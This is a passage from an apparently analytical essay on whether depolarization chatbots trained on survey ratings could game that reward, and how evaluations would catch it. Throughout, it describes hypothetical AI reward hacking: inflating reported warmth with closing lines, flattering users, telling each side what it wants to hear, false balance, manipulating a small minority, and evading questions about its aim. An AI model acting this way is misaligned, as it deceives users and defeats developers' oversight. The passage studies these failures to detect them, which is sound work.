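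Stray's aim of constructive conflict avoids much of this dispute, because two people can achieve that aim while staying at 1 and 7 on an immigration scale. Walter's Ukraine experiment changed people's positions but not their warmth toward opponents, which matters more by that standard. The experiment on partisan expectations changed warmth but not positions, so it came closer to Stray's aim.

A developer who agreed with Stray would base the reward only on feelings toward opponents, not on policy positions. This would remove the direct incentive to push people toward the middle, but an indirect one could remain if weakening people's convictions were an easy way to make them like their opponents more. The experiments so far suggest that it isn't, since Walter's chatbot on Ukraine and Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive one both moderated people's views without making them warmer toward opponents.

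## Could survey answers improve while attitudes stay the same?

A chatbot could also earn the reward by changing only what users report. Suppose the Democratic voter from the first example feels as cold toward Republicans after the conversation as before, but raises the rating from 20 to 30 because the researchers seem to want that. The chatbot earns the same 10 points it would have earned if the voter had warmed to Republicans.

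A rating *y* combines a feeling *f* with a shading *b*, the amount by which the person adjusts the answer when reporting it. The change in the rating is then:

$$y_{after} - y_{before} = (f_{after} - f_{before}) + (b_{after} - b_{before})$$

If someone always rates opponents 10 points more kindly than they feel, the error is the same in both surveys and cancels out. It affects the score only if it changes from one survey to the next, and the conversation in between could easily change it.

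### Reasons to give a warmer answer

A demand effect occurs when respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. The guess is easy when a survey asks about both parties before and after a ten-minute conversation about politics with a courteous chatbot. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) quotes a warning from other economists that demand effects are probably stronger when researchers compare answers from the same person, as the reward *R* does. Asking twice can also hide a real change, if users repeat their first answers to seem consistent. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes a study that saved its key question for the final survey because people might otherwise feel obliged to keep their opinions stable.

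People may also want to look tolerant, whatever they think the study is about. Oceno (2025), in *How social desirability bias impacts the expression of emotions*, argues that this kind of wish probably affects the emotions people express in surveys. The main American election survey, the ANES, used to send interviewers to people's homes and later moved online. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, found that the move had inflated the measured rise in polarization, and they think it plausible that people rate the parties less sincerely in front of an interviewer. People might also answer less sincerely if a chatbot asked them the thermometer questions itself.

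But *Social Desirability and Affective Polarization*, a 2023 study based on four surveys, found that partisans treat dislike of the other party as socially desirable. A Democrat with other Democrats in mind might therefore exaggerate their coldness toward Republicans. If the conversation with the chatbot made them think of a more mixed audience, they could stop exaggerating and rate Republicans higher without any change in attitude.

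People may also raise their ratings out of courtesy. After a pleasant talk with a chatbot that played a Republican, rating Republicans at 20 may feel rude. Even expecting a conversation may be enough to move such ratings. In Walter's second experiment, the recruitment platform required Walter to warn one group that they would be talking with another person. Before any conversation began, this group rated people with very different opinions at 56.8 on average, while the other two groups rated them at about 47.8. The groups' positions on immigration were about the same. Walter suggests that anticipating the conversation changed people's feelings. But it may have changed only how they reported those feelings, or people who felt colder toward those they disagreed with may have been less willing to take part.

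That nine-point difference also distorted the before-and-after comparison. Warmth fell among people a human had tried to persuade and rose among those who talked with the chatbot, but the first group still ended up warmer, at about 54 compared with 50. A developer using *R* would have preferred the chatbot, partly because its users had started lower.

A passing mood is harder to classify, since a person in a good mood may really feel warmer for an hour. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked to each other about their perfect day. Affective polarization fell by enough to reverse roughly two decades of increase, but the effect was gone within three months. Even right after the conversation, attitudes relevant to democratic accountability did not generally improve. The researchers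 suspected that the partners had come to seem more alike, but their evidence was inconclusive. A good mood is probably not the whole explanation, since chats about cats and dogs in a study by Lira Luttges and colleagues did not improve ratings of the other party.

People can also change how they read the scale. Suppose a user takes 0 to mean the worst people in American politics and rates Republicans at 20. After the chatbot compares today's disputes with a genocide, the user takes 0 to mean the worst people in history, and 35 seems a fairer rating for Republicans. The user's own party, already at 80, has less room to rise, so the gap between the two ratings narrows even though the user likes Republicans no better.

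### Where people start and who stays

Some improvement would happen without any chatbot. Survey answers contain random error, and an unusually extreme answer is likely to contain error in the extreme direction, so the same person's next answer will on average be less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Excluding people who start at the midpoint increases the apparent depolarization caused by careless answers. Suppose 100 people have views exactly in the middle of a 7-point scale but answer a little carelessly, so each time half choose 4, a quarter choose 3 and a quarter choose 5. A researcher who excludes everyone who chose 4 keeps 50 people, all one point from the midpoint. When these 50 answer again, about 25 choose 4. Their average distance from the midpoint falls from 1 to about 0.5, even though their views haven't changed.

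Walter's second experiment had this exclusion and no untreated group. Among people who talked with the chatbot, the average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 points. If 30% of them were like the careless moderates above, and everyone else gave the same answer twice, the average would have fallen by 0.15 without any persuasion. The human persuaders also moved 0.12 points toward the midpoint, although nobody was trying to move them. That might be ordinary drift, in which case the chatbot added almost nothing. But the persuaders had also seen arguments for both sides, so they can't serve as an untreated group.

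Walter's first experiment suggests the drift may be smaller. In its control group, 9.1% moved toward the midpoint and 6.7% moved away. If each of them moved by one point, the average distance fell by only about 0.02, but that group's validating chatbot may have held back some of the drift. In the second experiment, the drift should be about the same in all three groups, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them.

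In training, regression to the mean would add to the reward whatever the chatbot wrote, but it could still make some replies look more effective than they are. Suppose a chatbot tends to apologize when users sound angry, and angry users tend to give extreme first ratings. Their second ratings will be less extreme on average even if the apologies do nothing, and a reward model could learn to score apologies highly. Comparing several conversations that start from the same user, or from very similar users, would remove most of this error.

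Average ratings can also rise without any average change in attitudes because the feeling thermometer stops at 0. Tyler and Iyengar report that the share of partisans who rated the other party at 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020. Someone at 0 can't give a lower rating. If a conversation warms one such user by 10 points and angers another just as much, their ratings go from 0 and 0 to 10 and 0. The average rating rises by 5 points, although the two changes in attitude cancel out.

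#### When the coldest users quit

Averages also change when people leave. Suppose 95 of 100 users rate the other party at 30 and the other five rate it at 0, for an average of 28.5. If those five quit before the second survey, the average rises 1.5 points to 30, even though every user feels the same as before.

A developer can avoid this error by comparing each user's second rating with that user's first. The 95 who stay then show no change. But this doesn't correct for users who leave because of the conversation. Suppose a chatbot's bluntness makes five other users 20 points colder and has no effect on anyone else. If all 100 users answer the second survey, the average change is −1. If the five are annoyed enough to quit before the second survey, the average change is 0, so the chatbot scores better by driving them away.

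Real surveys show effects of about this size. The election survey contains more strong partisans than a less political national survey. When Tyler and Iyengar recalculated the results using the other survey's mix of strong and weak partisans, the rise in affective polarization between 1978 and 2020 shrank from 30.9 points to 29.3. That 1.6-point difference is small for a trend over four decades, but it would be more than half of a chatbot's total effect if that effect were three points.

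### How large are demand effects?

Researchers have worried about demand effects since at least the 1960s, and the best evidence from surveys is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents, who gave over 28,000 responses. In one, people chose between news stories from different outlets. In another, they decided whether to support attacking a country developing nuclear weapons, which was described to some respondents as a democracy and to others as not a democracy.

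The researchers told some respondents what they expected to find and left others to guess. They then compared the experiment's effect in the two groups:

$$D = (\bar{y}_{treated} - \bar{y}_{control})_{told} - (\bar{y}_{treated} - \bar{y}_{control})_{not\ told}$$

If respondents try to help, *D* should be positive, but it was close to zero on average. In two of the experiments, Mummolo and Peterson also gave some respondents the opposite prediction and a plausible reason for it, but the results didn't move toward that prediction either.

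When the researchers offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis, the effect in the nuclear weapons experiment grew by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The same offer made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company, whose respondents seemed less attentive. Many people couldn't pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it.

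Mummolo and Peterson also checked whether people who guess a study's hypothesis on their own give answers that support it more. The difference they estimated could have been due to chance, but if accurate, it would inflate a typical effect from about 18 points to 21 on a 100-point scale. They conclude that demand effects rarely matter unless a study is looking for very small effects. Depolarization studies often look for effects that small, and three extra points would have doubled the effect of some of the chatbots in the experiment on partisan expectations.

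De Quidt and colleagues tried to put limits on demand effects. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected people to do more of something than usual, and told others that they expected less. If these hints are stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions, the answer that people would give without any demand lies between the two results:

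$$a_{less} \;\leq\; a_{natural} \;\leq\; a_{more}$$

The hints moved behaviour by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. An explicit request, which began "You will do us a favor if you", moved it by about 0.6, and by more than 1 in the most responsive task. If ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 20 points, these average shifts would be 2.6 and 12 points. The tasks were economic games and choices, so political feelings may respond differently.

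Walter uses the smaller figure to argue that demand can't explain the first experiment's effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. But the chatbot told people openly that the moderate position was best, so the figure for explicit requests, 0.6, may be the fairer comparison, and it is larger than the effect. The chatbot's openness also weakens Walter's argument that participants couldn't tell whether changing their mind or resisting persuasion was the desirable response. The survival of the effect in a disguised survey a month later is much better evidence against demand.

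### Why training could make them larger

These studies used fixed treatments, whereas training a chatbot would favor whichever replies improved survey answers most. No one has measured demand effects in a chatbot trained on survey answers, so the argument that follows is untested.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to end a conversation, and none changes how users feel about the opposing political party. Each ending may still raise or lower the rating users report, and these effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tests a typical ending will find an effect near zero and correctly conclude that typical endings are harmless. But the best of the 1,000 will raise the reported rating by about 3 points, and training could find it with enough conversations.

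Training could favour a line that doesn't mention the survey, such as "It means a lot when people can see the good in the other side", which comes close to asking for a favour. De Quidt and colleagues found large effects for explicit requests, which suggests that training could find lines that change answers. Their method of setting limits on such effects could also fail here, because it assumes that the researcher's hint is stronger than any hint the participant has already picked up. Ten minutes with a chatbot selected for its effect on answers might easily have more influence than one sentence of instructions.

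Mummolo and Peterson's results count against this argument. If many people miss a plainly stated hypothesis, and 25 cents doesn't change their answers, a chatbot may not achieve much by hinting. But their respondents had to work out which answer would support a comparison between groups, whereas a user who wants to please a depolarization chatbot only has to choose a higher number. Courtesy, mood and a new reading of the scale can also change answers without users guessing anything, so experiments that reveal the hypothesis can't measure how much a chatbot could be trained to raise scores in these ways.

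Tyler and Iyengar also had 1,000 people answer either about 40 questions on politics or a similar survey about phones, food and shopping, then rate the two parties. The political questions had no clear effect on the thermometer gap. The ratings therefore seem fairly robust to what people have just been thinking about, although nobody had selected those questions to move the ratings.

### Fading and faking

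Most depolarization effects are brief. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies. On average, the treatments reduced partisan animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. Three-quarters of the reduction had disappeared after one week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*.

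It is tempting to conclude that the change was never real. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes this hypothesis: people say what they think researchers want straight after a treatment, and later they stop. But real changes fade as well. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, surveyed the same people four times and found that what news coverage did for their beliefs about climate change wore off. People forget things, and they keep hearing from the other side. Whether a change lasts and whether it is real are separate questions:

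| | Fades | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Real change in feeling** | A user warms to opponents, then cools again after two weeks of angry news | A user makes a friend in the other party |
| **Change in answers only** | A user is polite to a friendly chatbot and forgets it by the next week | A user remembers the earlier answer and repeats it to seem consistent |

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* could not rule out demand effects and treated its immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change. The effects had mostly disappeared after a month.

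In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to make them stricter about some and more lenient about others. Their judgements had shifted more two weeks later than immediately afterwards. Politeness to the chatbot is an unlikely explanation, because it probably wouldn't grow over two weeks and participants hadn't noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. However, the sample is small, and judging a scenario is different from liking a group of people.

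Holliday and colleagues tested repeating a treatment with more than 5,000 people, and giving several treatments in one sitting with another 3,500. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* found a temporary benefit from repeating messages about climate change in a study of 2,588 people. One week later, 83% of the effect remained after three messages, compared with 32% after one. By eight weeks the advantage had disappeared.

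Suppose someone uses a chatbot every week, and each conversation makes them 5 points warmer toward the other party, but the warmth is gone by the next conversation. They score 20 on the survey before each conversation and 25 on the survey after it. Over ten conversations, the reward *R* would add up to 50 points for the same brief 5-point change, even if every answer were sincere. Measuring each user's progress from their first survey would prevent this.

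### Follow-ups in disguise

An obfuscated follow-up is a later survey of the same people, disguised as an unrelated study. It repeats the key question when people have no obvious reason to connect it with the chatbot. The researchers then compare answers between the groups that talked with different chatbots.

Walter's follow-up survey came from a researcher account with a different name. It had a new header, layout and colour scheme, and filler questions surrounded the one about Ukraine. A summary of the method on the World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests going further and having a different organization run the second survey. It also recommends making answers more anonymous and asking participants what they think the study was about. The summary draws on *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a review of studies that give people information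 and measure how they respond.

Some researchers disguise the original experiment instead. Zhu and colleagues told participants they were contributing opinions for training an AI, and explained the real purpose only after data collection had ended.

If an effect survives a well-disguised follow-up, courtesy, mood and a wish to help the original researchers become poor explanations. Others remain possible:

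- People who want to look tolerant may want to do so in every survey, and a conversation could strengthen that wish for weeks.
- A new reading of the scale could last just as long as a new feeling.
- Some participants may recognize the question, which has to be the same for the answers to be comparable.
- The coldest people may not come back. Even if those who return first responded to the chatbot like everyone else, as in Walter's study, they could have differed in what happened to them afterwards.

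An effect that disappears by the follow-up is even harder to interpret, because participants may have been polite the first time or may really have felt warmer for a few days. A survey run by someone else the next morning would distinguish between these explanations better than one a month later. A real but short-lived change would be less likely to have faded, and participants would already be away from the chatbot and the original researchers.

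A company would struggle to hide the survey's connection to its chatbot. If the questions appear in its own app, users will make the connection. The company would need to hire an outside pollster and get users' permission to be contacted without telling them exactly why, and it could afford to do this for only a small share of conversations.

### What if users knew the aim?

A developer could do the opposite and tell users what the chatbot is for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, but people saw different notices:

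| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking with an AI. Even without it, at least 98% said so. Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to tell users when they are talking with an AI, so a depolarization chatbot could comply and probably still get much the same score.

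A notice disclosing the chatbot's aim cut the shift in half. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. People who read the notice argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, but they still wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

People who were told in the notice which way the chatbot was meant to move them moved less. This is some evidence against demand effects, because people trying to please would have moved more. But the aim was a campaign's, and people may feel no need to please a campaign. They may be more willing to please researchers, or to support a goal as widely approved as getting along with other people.

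Disclosure could therefore raise or lower a depolarization score. A notice that reads "This chatbot is trying to make you feel warmer toward Republicans" might put a Democrat on guard, as disclosure did in the British experiment. The Democrat might also infer from it which answer a decent person would give. If users resisted the arguments but raised their ratings anyway, the score might be about the same as without the notice. No experiment has tested a notice like this with thermometer ratings.

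If disclosure did lower the score, training would favour evasion. A chatbot asked whether it was trying to change how the user felt would score higher by evading the question than by honestly saying yes. Disclosure wouldn't depend on the model if it came from a notice outside the chatbot's control, like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put on the survey page. But the company could still choose the wording, and it would have the same reason to make the notice vague.

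## Which of these failures would current studies miss?

A developer checking whether a trained chatbot had found one of these shortcuts would probably start with researchers' existing methods. Most studies survey people immediately before and after a conversation. Some add a randomized control group, which talks with a chatbot about something else, or an obfuscated follow-up. Others record behaviour, such as giving money to an opponent. Researchers can also ask people on both sides of an issue to rate the chatbot's replies, or have another AI grade the replies for balance. The newest method compares how chatbots change opinions with how opinions change when citizens deliberate together.

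The table rates how well each method would detect a chatbot that raised its score through one of the five failures, by making people like their own side less, or by converting only one side. "Caught" means anyone who looked for the failure would find it in the data. "Partly" means they would find only some forms of it or couldn't be sure of the cause, and "missed" means the chatbot would look fine. Nobody has tried these methods on a chatbot trained to depolarize, so the ratings are inferences from how each method works.

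| Failure | Before-and-after survey | Randomized control | Obfuscated follow-up | Behavioural outcome | Approval from both sides | AI-graded balance | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Telling each side what it wants to hear | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly | Missed |
| False balance | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly |
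| Pull toward the middle | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Inflated survey answers | Missed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Cooling toward one's own side | Caught | Caught | Caught | Partly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| One-sided conversion | Caught | Caught | Caught | Partly | Missed | Partly | Caught |

No method fully catches any of the five failures. Surveys do catch cooling and one-sided conversion if researchers report each rating and each party separately, but not if they publish only the gap.

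A study with a randomized control group can still miss flattery, because the control group shows only that the conversation had an effect. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot flattered people and still narrowed the gap between their decisions. People's guesses about what others would choose also moved closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations, so a measure of perceived disagreement would have improved too. The researchers knew that the chatbot was sycophantic only because they had separately counted its arguments. If flattery works by putting people in a good mood, a follow-up survey might help, because the mood should wear off.

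A follow-up would not expose a chatbot that told every user that most of their opponents agreed with them, because people can believe a falsehood for months. The longer they believed it, the better the chatbot's results would look. Measures of behaviour could mislead in the same way, since a Democrat who wrongly thinks most Republicans share their view on immigration may well be more generous to a Republican. Approval ratings like those Stray and colleagues collected would expose some of this, but only if Republicans rated what the chatbot had told Democrats about them.

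False balance is the hardest failure to detect, because most of these methods never compare the chatbot's statements with the evidence. The PARETO study left out purely factual disputes, and an AI grader that scores answers for balance may rate a falsely balanced answer higher. Deliberative polls offer a little protection because participants can question experts. If the polls moved people toward the evidence and a chatbot moved them toward the midpoint, comparing the results would show the difference.

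Inflated answers have several causes, and each method removes only some of them. A control group accounts for ordinary drift between two surveys, and a disguised follow-up removes most of the effect of politeness. Behaviour that costs money should be harder to fake, but explicit requests from researchers also shifted choices about money in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments.

### Attitudes and behaviour can come apart

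Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, most of whom talked with a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. These conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

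The chatbots that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among people who already had.

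These correlations are imprecise because there are so few versions to compare. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. In the megastudy of 25 treatments, by contrast, effects on warmth toward opponents and on gifts to them were closely linked. The strength of the link may depend on the behaviour measured. Giving money to an opponent expresses warmth fairly directly, whereas someone can support a petition and never get round to signing it.

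*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In a contest with professional fundraisers, AI's advantage over human persuaders extended from attitudes to real donations. But the researchers had told the model to use a strategy meant for donations, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot selected for changing attitudes would also change behaviour.

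A gift to an opponent would test a depolarization chatbot better than a petition would. If ratings rose but gifts didn't, the developer would have reason to doubt the ratings, though a real but weak change in feeling could produce the same result.

### Chatbots compared with deliberating citizens

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers survey questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts. Then everyone answers the same survey questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and organizers have since used it more than 150 times in 50 countries.

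*DeliberationBench* uses these polls as a standard for judging chatbots. It assumes that people who change their minds in a deliberative poll do so mostly for good reasons, such as new information and discussion. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as the poll did, its influence is less worrying than if it moves them the opposite way. This avoids deciding in advance which opinions people should hold.

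The researchers took their standard from four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals in 12 topics, including taxes, voting rules, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed one of the topics, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. Participants rated their support for the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

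About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing policy probably caused it.

Polarization behaved differently:

- **Spread of opinions.** In the polls, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points. After the chats it rose, by 0.11 points for questions about American politics and 0.10 for questions about chatbots. The rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group, so the conversations may not have caused it.
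- **Gap between the parties.** The difference between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls. After the chats it was 0.03 points larger, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The average opinion can change by the same amount whether polarization falls or rises. Suppose two groups of equal size give a proposal average ratings of 2 and 8, for an overall average of 5. A deliberative poll would move them to 4 and 7, while talking with a chatbot instead would move them to 2 and 9. The overall average rises to 5.5 in both cases, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 6 to 3 in the poll and grows to 7 after the chat.

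The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy may explain the difference, because chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear. Deliberative polls differ from chats in other ways, such as giving people briefing materials and access to experts, and any of these might have reduced polarization.

If sycophancy was the cause, the lack of depolarization was a useful warning sign. Training a chatbot to narrow the gap would remove that sign, even if the chatbot kept flattering people. The comparison would also show whether one party moved much more than the other, but this wouldn't count as a fault if the same thing had happened in the polls.

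Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that developers should not use it as a training target. They don't consider a perfect correlation with the polls ideal, but they see a correlation of zero or below as cause for concern. A chatbot might also move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, or by telling only one side of the story. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

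Polls go out of date, which is partly why the researchers left out immigration, a topic that users of a depolarization chatbot would probably bring up. The researchers also plan to test new models on simulated users, and to run an experiment with real people only when the simulation finds something unusual. That would save a lot of money, but if the simulated users lacked some human weakness, such as giving warmer ratings out of politeness, a chatbot that exploited it might never trigger the human test.

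### The strongest field experiment

The most demanding test of depolarization in everyday life so far involved social media feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 Americans who had installed a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group kept its ordinary feeds, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

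- one that moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning
- one that did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and similar content
- one that replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties
- one that replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value
- one that added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum

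This design has several strengths that most chatbot experiments lack. People used their own accounts for months, and the control group's feeds passed through the same server with the same delay. The researchers also published their choice of main outcomes in advance. The algorithms selected posts by text or source, without using participants' survey answers, so the thermometer ratings were an independent check.

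Averaged across the five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people were having friends in each party. The gap in thermometer ratings alone shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

About half of the drop in polarization came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Those feelings cooled by 0.028 standard deviations, while feelings toward the other party warmed by 0.025. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. Polarization fell by about the same amount among Democrats as among everyone else.

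Most of the other outcomes didn't change significantly, including support for partisan violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, empathy with opponents, well-being and knowledge of the news. People became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that seeing more news about the other party may be "just kind of a downer". A developer who looked only at the polarization index would have missed the worse experiences and the lack of progress on empathy and violence.

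The feed built around approval from both parties reduced polarization by only 0.011 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The researchers also couldn't statistically distinguish its effect from those of the more successful feeds. They hadn't systematically checked whether the language model correctly predicted what each party would value, so the weak result may reflect poor predictions.

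Participants in the experiment still had the altered feeds when they took the surveys, so the results show that the effect of such an algorithm can last through months of use, but not what would happen after someone switched back. The project's summary goes further and calls the effect permanent, in contrast to one-off treatments that reduce polarization by more but soon wear off.

The experiment was also expensive. The researchers screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, little more than half kept it for a week, and 53% of those completed a later survey. Dropout was about the same in every group, so it is less likely to have distorted the results. A chatbot version would probably cost about as much. It would also need extra checks for flattery and tailored messages, because a chatbot writes its own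 replies, while these feeds mostly selected what other people had written.

### Rare actions and rare victims

Few people take political action after a conversation, which makes behaviour hard to study. When Walter gave participants a link for contacting their representative, so few used it that the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbot had made a difference. Click rates were similar to those for advertisements, typically between 1% and 5%.

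Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who take some action from 3% to 4%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, the number of people *n* they need in each group is:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

Walter's first experiment had about 400 people per group. With groups that size, a study could reliably detect an increase from 3% only if the rate rose above 7%. A finding of "no significant difference" in a sample this small is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

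Harm to a small minority is harder still to detect. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to manipulate the 2% of users on whom manipulation worked. If a depolarization chatbot shifted 2% of users by one standard deviation each and left everyone else alone, the average would move by *d* = 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting this requires:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

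In the feed experiment, the thermometer gap had a standard deviation of 35 points. A shift of that size would be large for the people affected but would move the average by only 0.7 points. Recruiting two groups of 39,000 at the feed experiment's price of about $43 per person would cost roughly $3.3 million. A study of short chats would be cheaper because participants wouldn't have to install anything.

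Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for each person's first rating. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.9, about 7,400 people per group are enough. But even a perfectly measured average wouldn't show whose views had changed. It would rise by 0.02 standard deviations whether 2% of users shifted by a full standard deviation or everyone shifted by 0.02. To tell these cases apart, a developer would also have to compare how many people in each group had unusually large changes.

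### Why the training survey is a poor test

A developer might naturally test the finished chatbot with the same survey that supplied its reward. If a conversation makes people 3 points warmer toward the other party, and training has added a closing line that inflates their ratings by another 6, the survey would show a 9-point gain.

The developer tests the chatbot on 10,000 new users and finds a 9-point increase, as in training. This test would have exposed a result that was due to chance, but the closing line works on new users too, so a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Adding a control group that talks about travel wouldn't help either, since its members never read the line. Using the reward model to evaluate the chatbot would be worse, because the chatbot may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes as well.

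Using an AI judge to measure balance has the same weakness when the judge's scores were also the training reward, as in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The researchers tested with a different judge, which helps, but two judges may miss the same kinds of slant.

### A better check

A more reliable evaluation would include measures the chatbot wasn't trained on. A developer who trained on thermometer ratings could hold out gifts to opponents, the accuracy of people's guesses about opponents, and support for political violence, then compare the chatbot's effect on each measure before and after training. If the effect on ratings tripled while the effect on gifts stayed the same, the extra warmth would be suspicious.

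The held-out measures need to be hard to improve by the same shortcut. A question about being comfortable with friends in the other party would be a poor choice, because a user who raises a thermometer rating out of politeness would probably answer that question more kindly too. A survey by an outside pollster some days later would be better, though it would cost more and many users wouldn't respond. Some measures also have little room to improve, so a lack of progress on them wouldn't prove that the chatbot had gamed its reward. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu and colleagues expected this problem with support for democratic norms.

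Held-out measures become less reliable the more developers use them to choose between versions of a chatbot. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the one with the best results for gifts, then gifts have become a target too. Saving one measure for a single test before release would reduce the problem. The developer would then have to accept a bad result instead of making small changes until the chatbot passed.

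Paired-user tests would check for tailored messages and are relatively cheap, because software can play the users. A chatbot could still pass by telling both sides the same falsehood, or by tailoring its answers only to people whose history it knows.

Separate accuracy scores would catch many shared falsehoods. Fact-checkers could compare a sample of the chatbot's claims with published evidence, and its claims about voters with opinion polls. This takes skilled labour, and the polls would need regular updating. Accuracy scores would still miss replies that are true but selective, such as a list of correct facts that all favour one conclusion, and they can't settle questions of value.

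Reporting results by side requires more participants, though no extra questions. Suppose a study is just large enough to detect the chatbot's average effect. To detect a difference of that size between the effects on Democrats and Republicans, it would need about four times as many participants, because each party makes up half the sample and the difference combines the errors in both estimates.

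The feed experiment shows why this can be worthwhile. On average, the alternative feeds had no clear effect on people's knowledge of the news. But knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats, while it rose slightly among Democrats. The result needs confirmation, because the researchers compared many subgroups and tested knowledge with only a few headlines. Still, the difference between the two groups was large relative to its margin of error, and it wasn't visible in the overall average.

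Breaking results down by party would still miss a chatbot that manipulated a few people on each side. Reading transcripts would find such cases much more efficiently. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whereas detecting the effect in an average would take tens of thousands of participants. Reviewers would have to recognize the manipulation, though, and they would need more than one example to establish a pattern. Users would also have to consent to strangers reading their political conversations.

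Comparisons can make transcripts easier to judge. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained versions of four models on the preferences of Democrats or Republicans. It then gave them the same 200 posts from a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and compared how strongly they validated the posters. A developer could similarly compare a chatbot's replies before and after depolarization training, including on nonpolitical subjects. The study also searched the training data for examples resembling the replies, but it cautions that a close match doesn't show that an example caused a reply.

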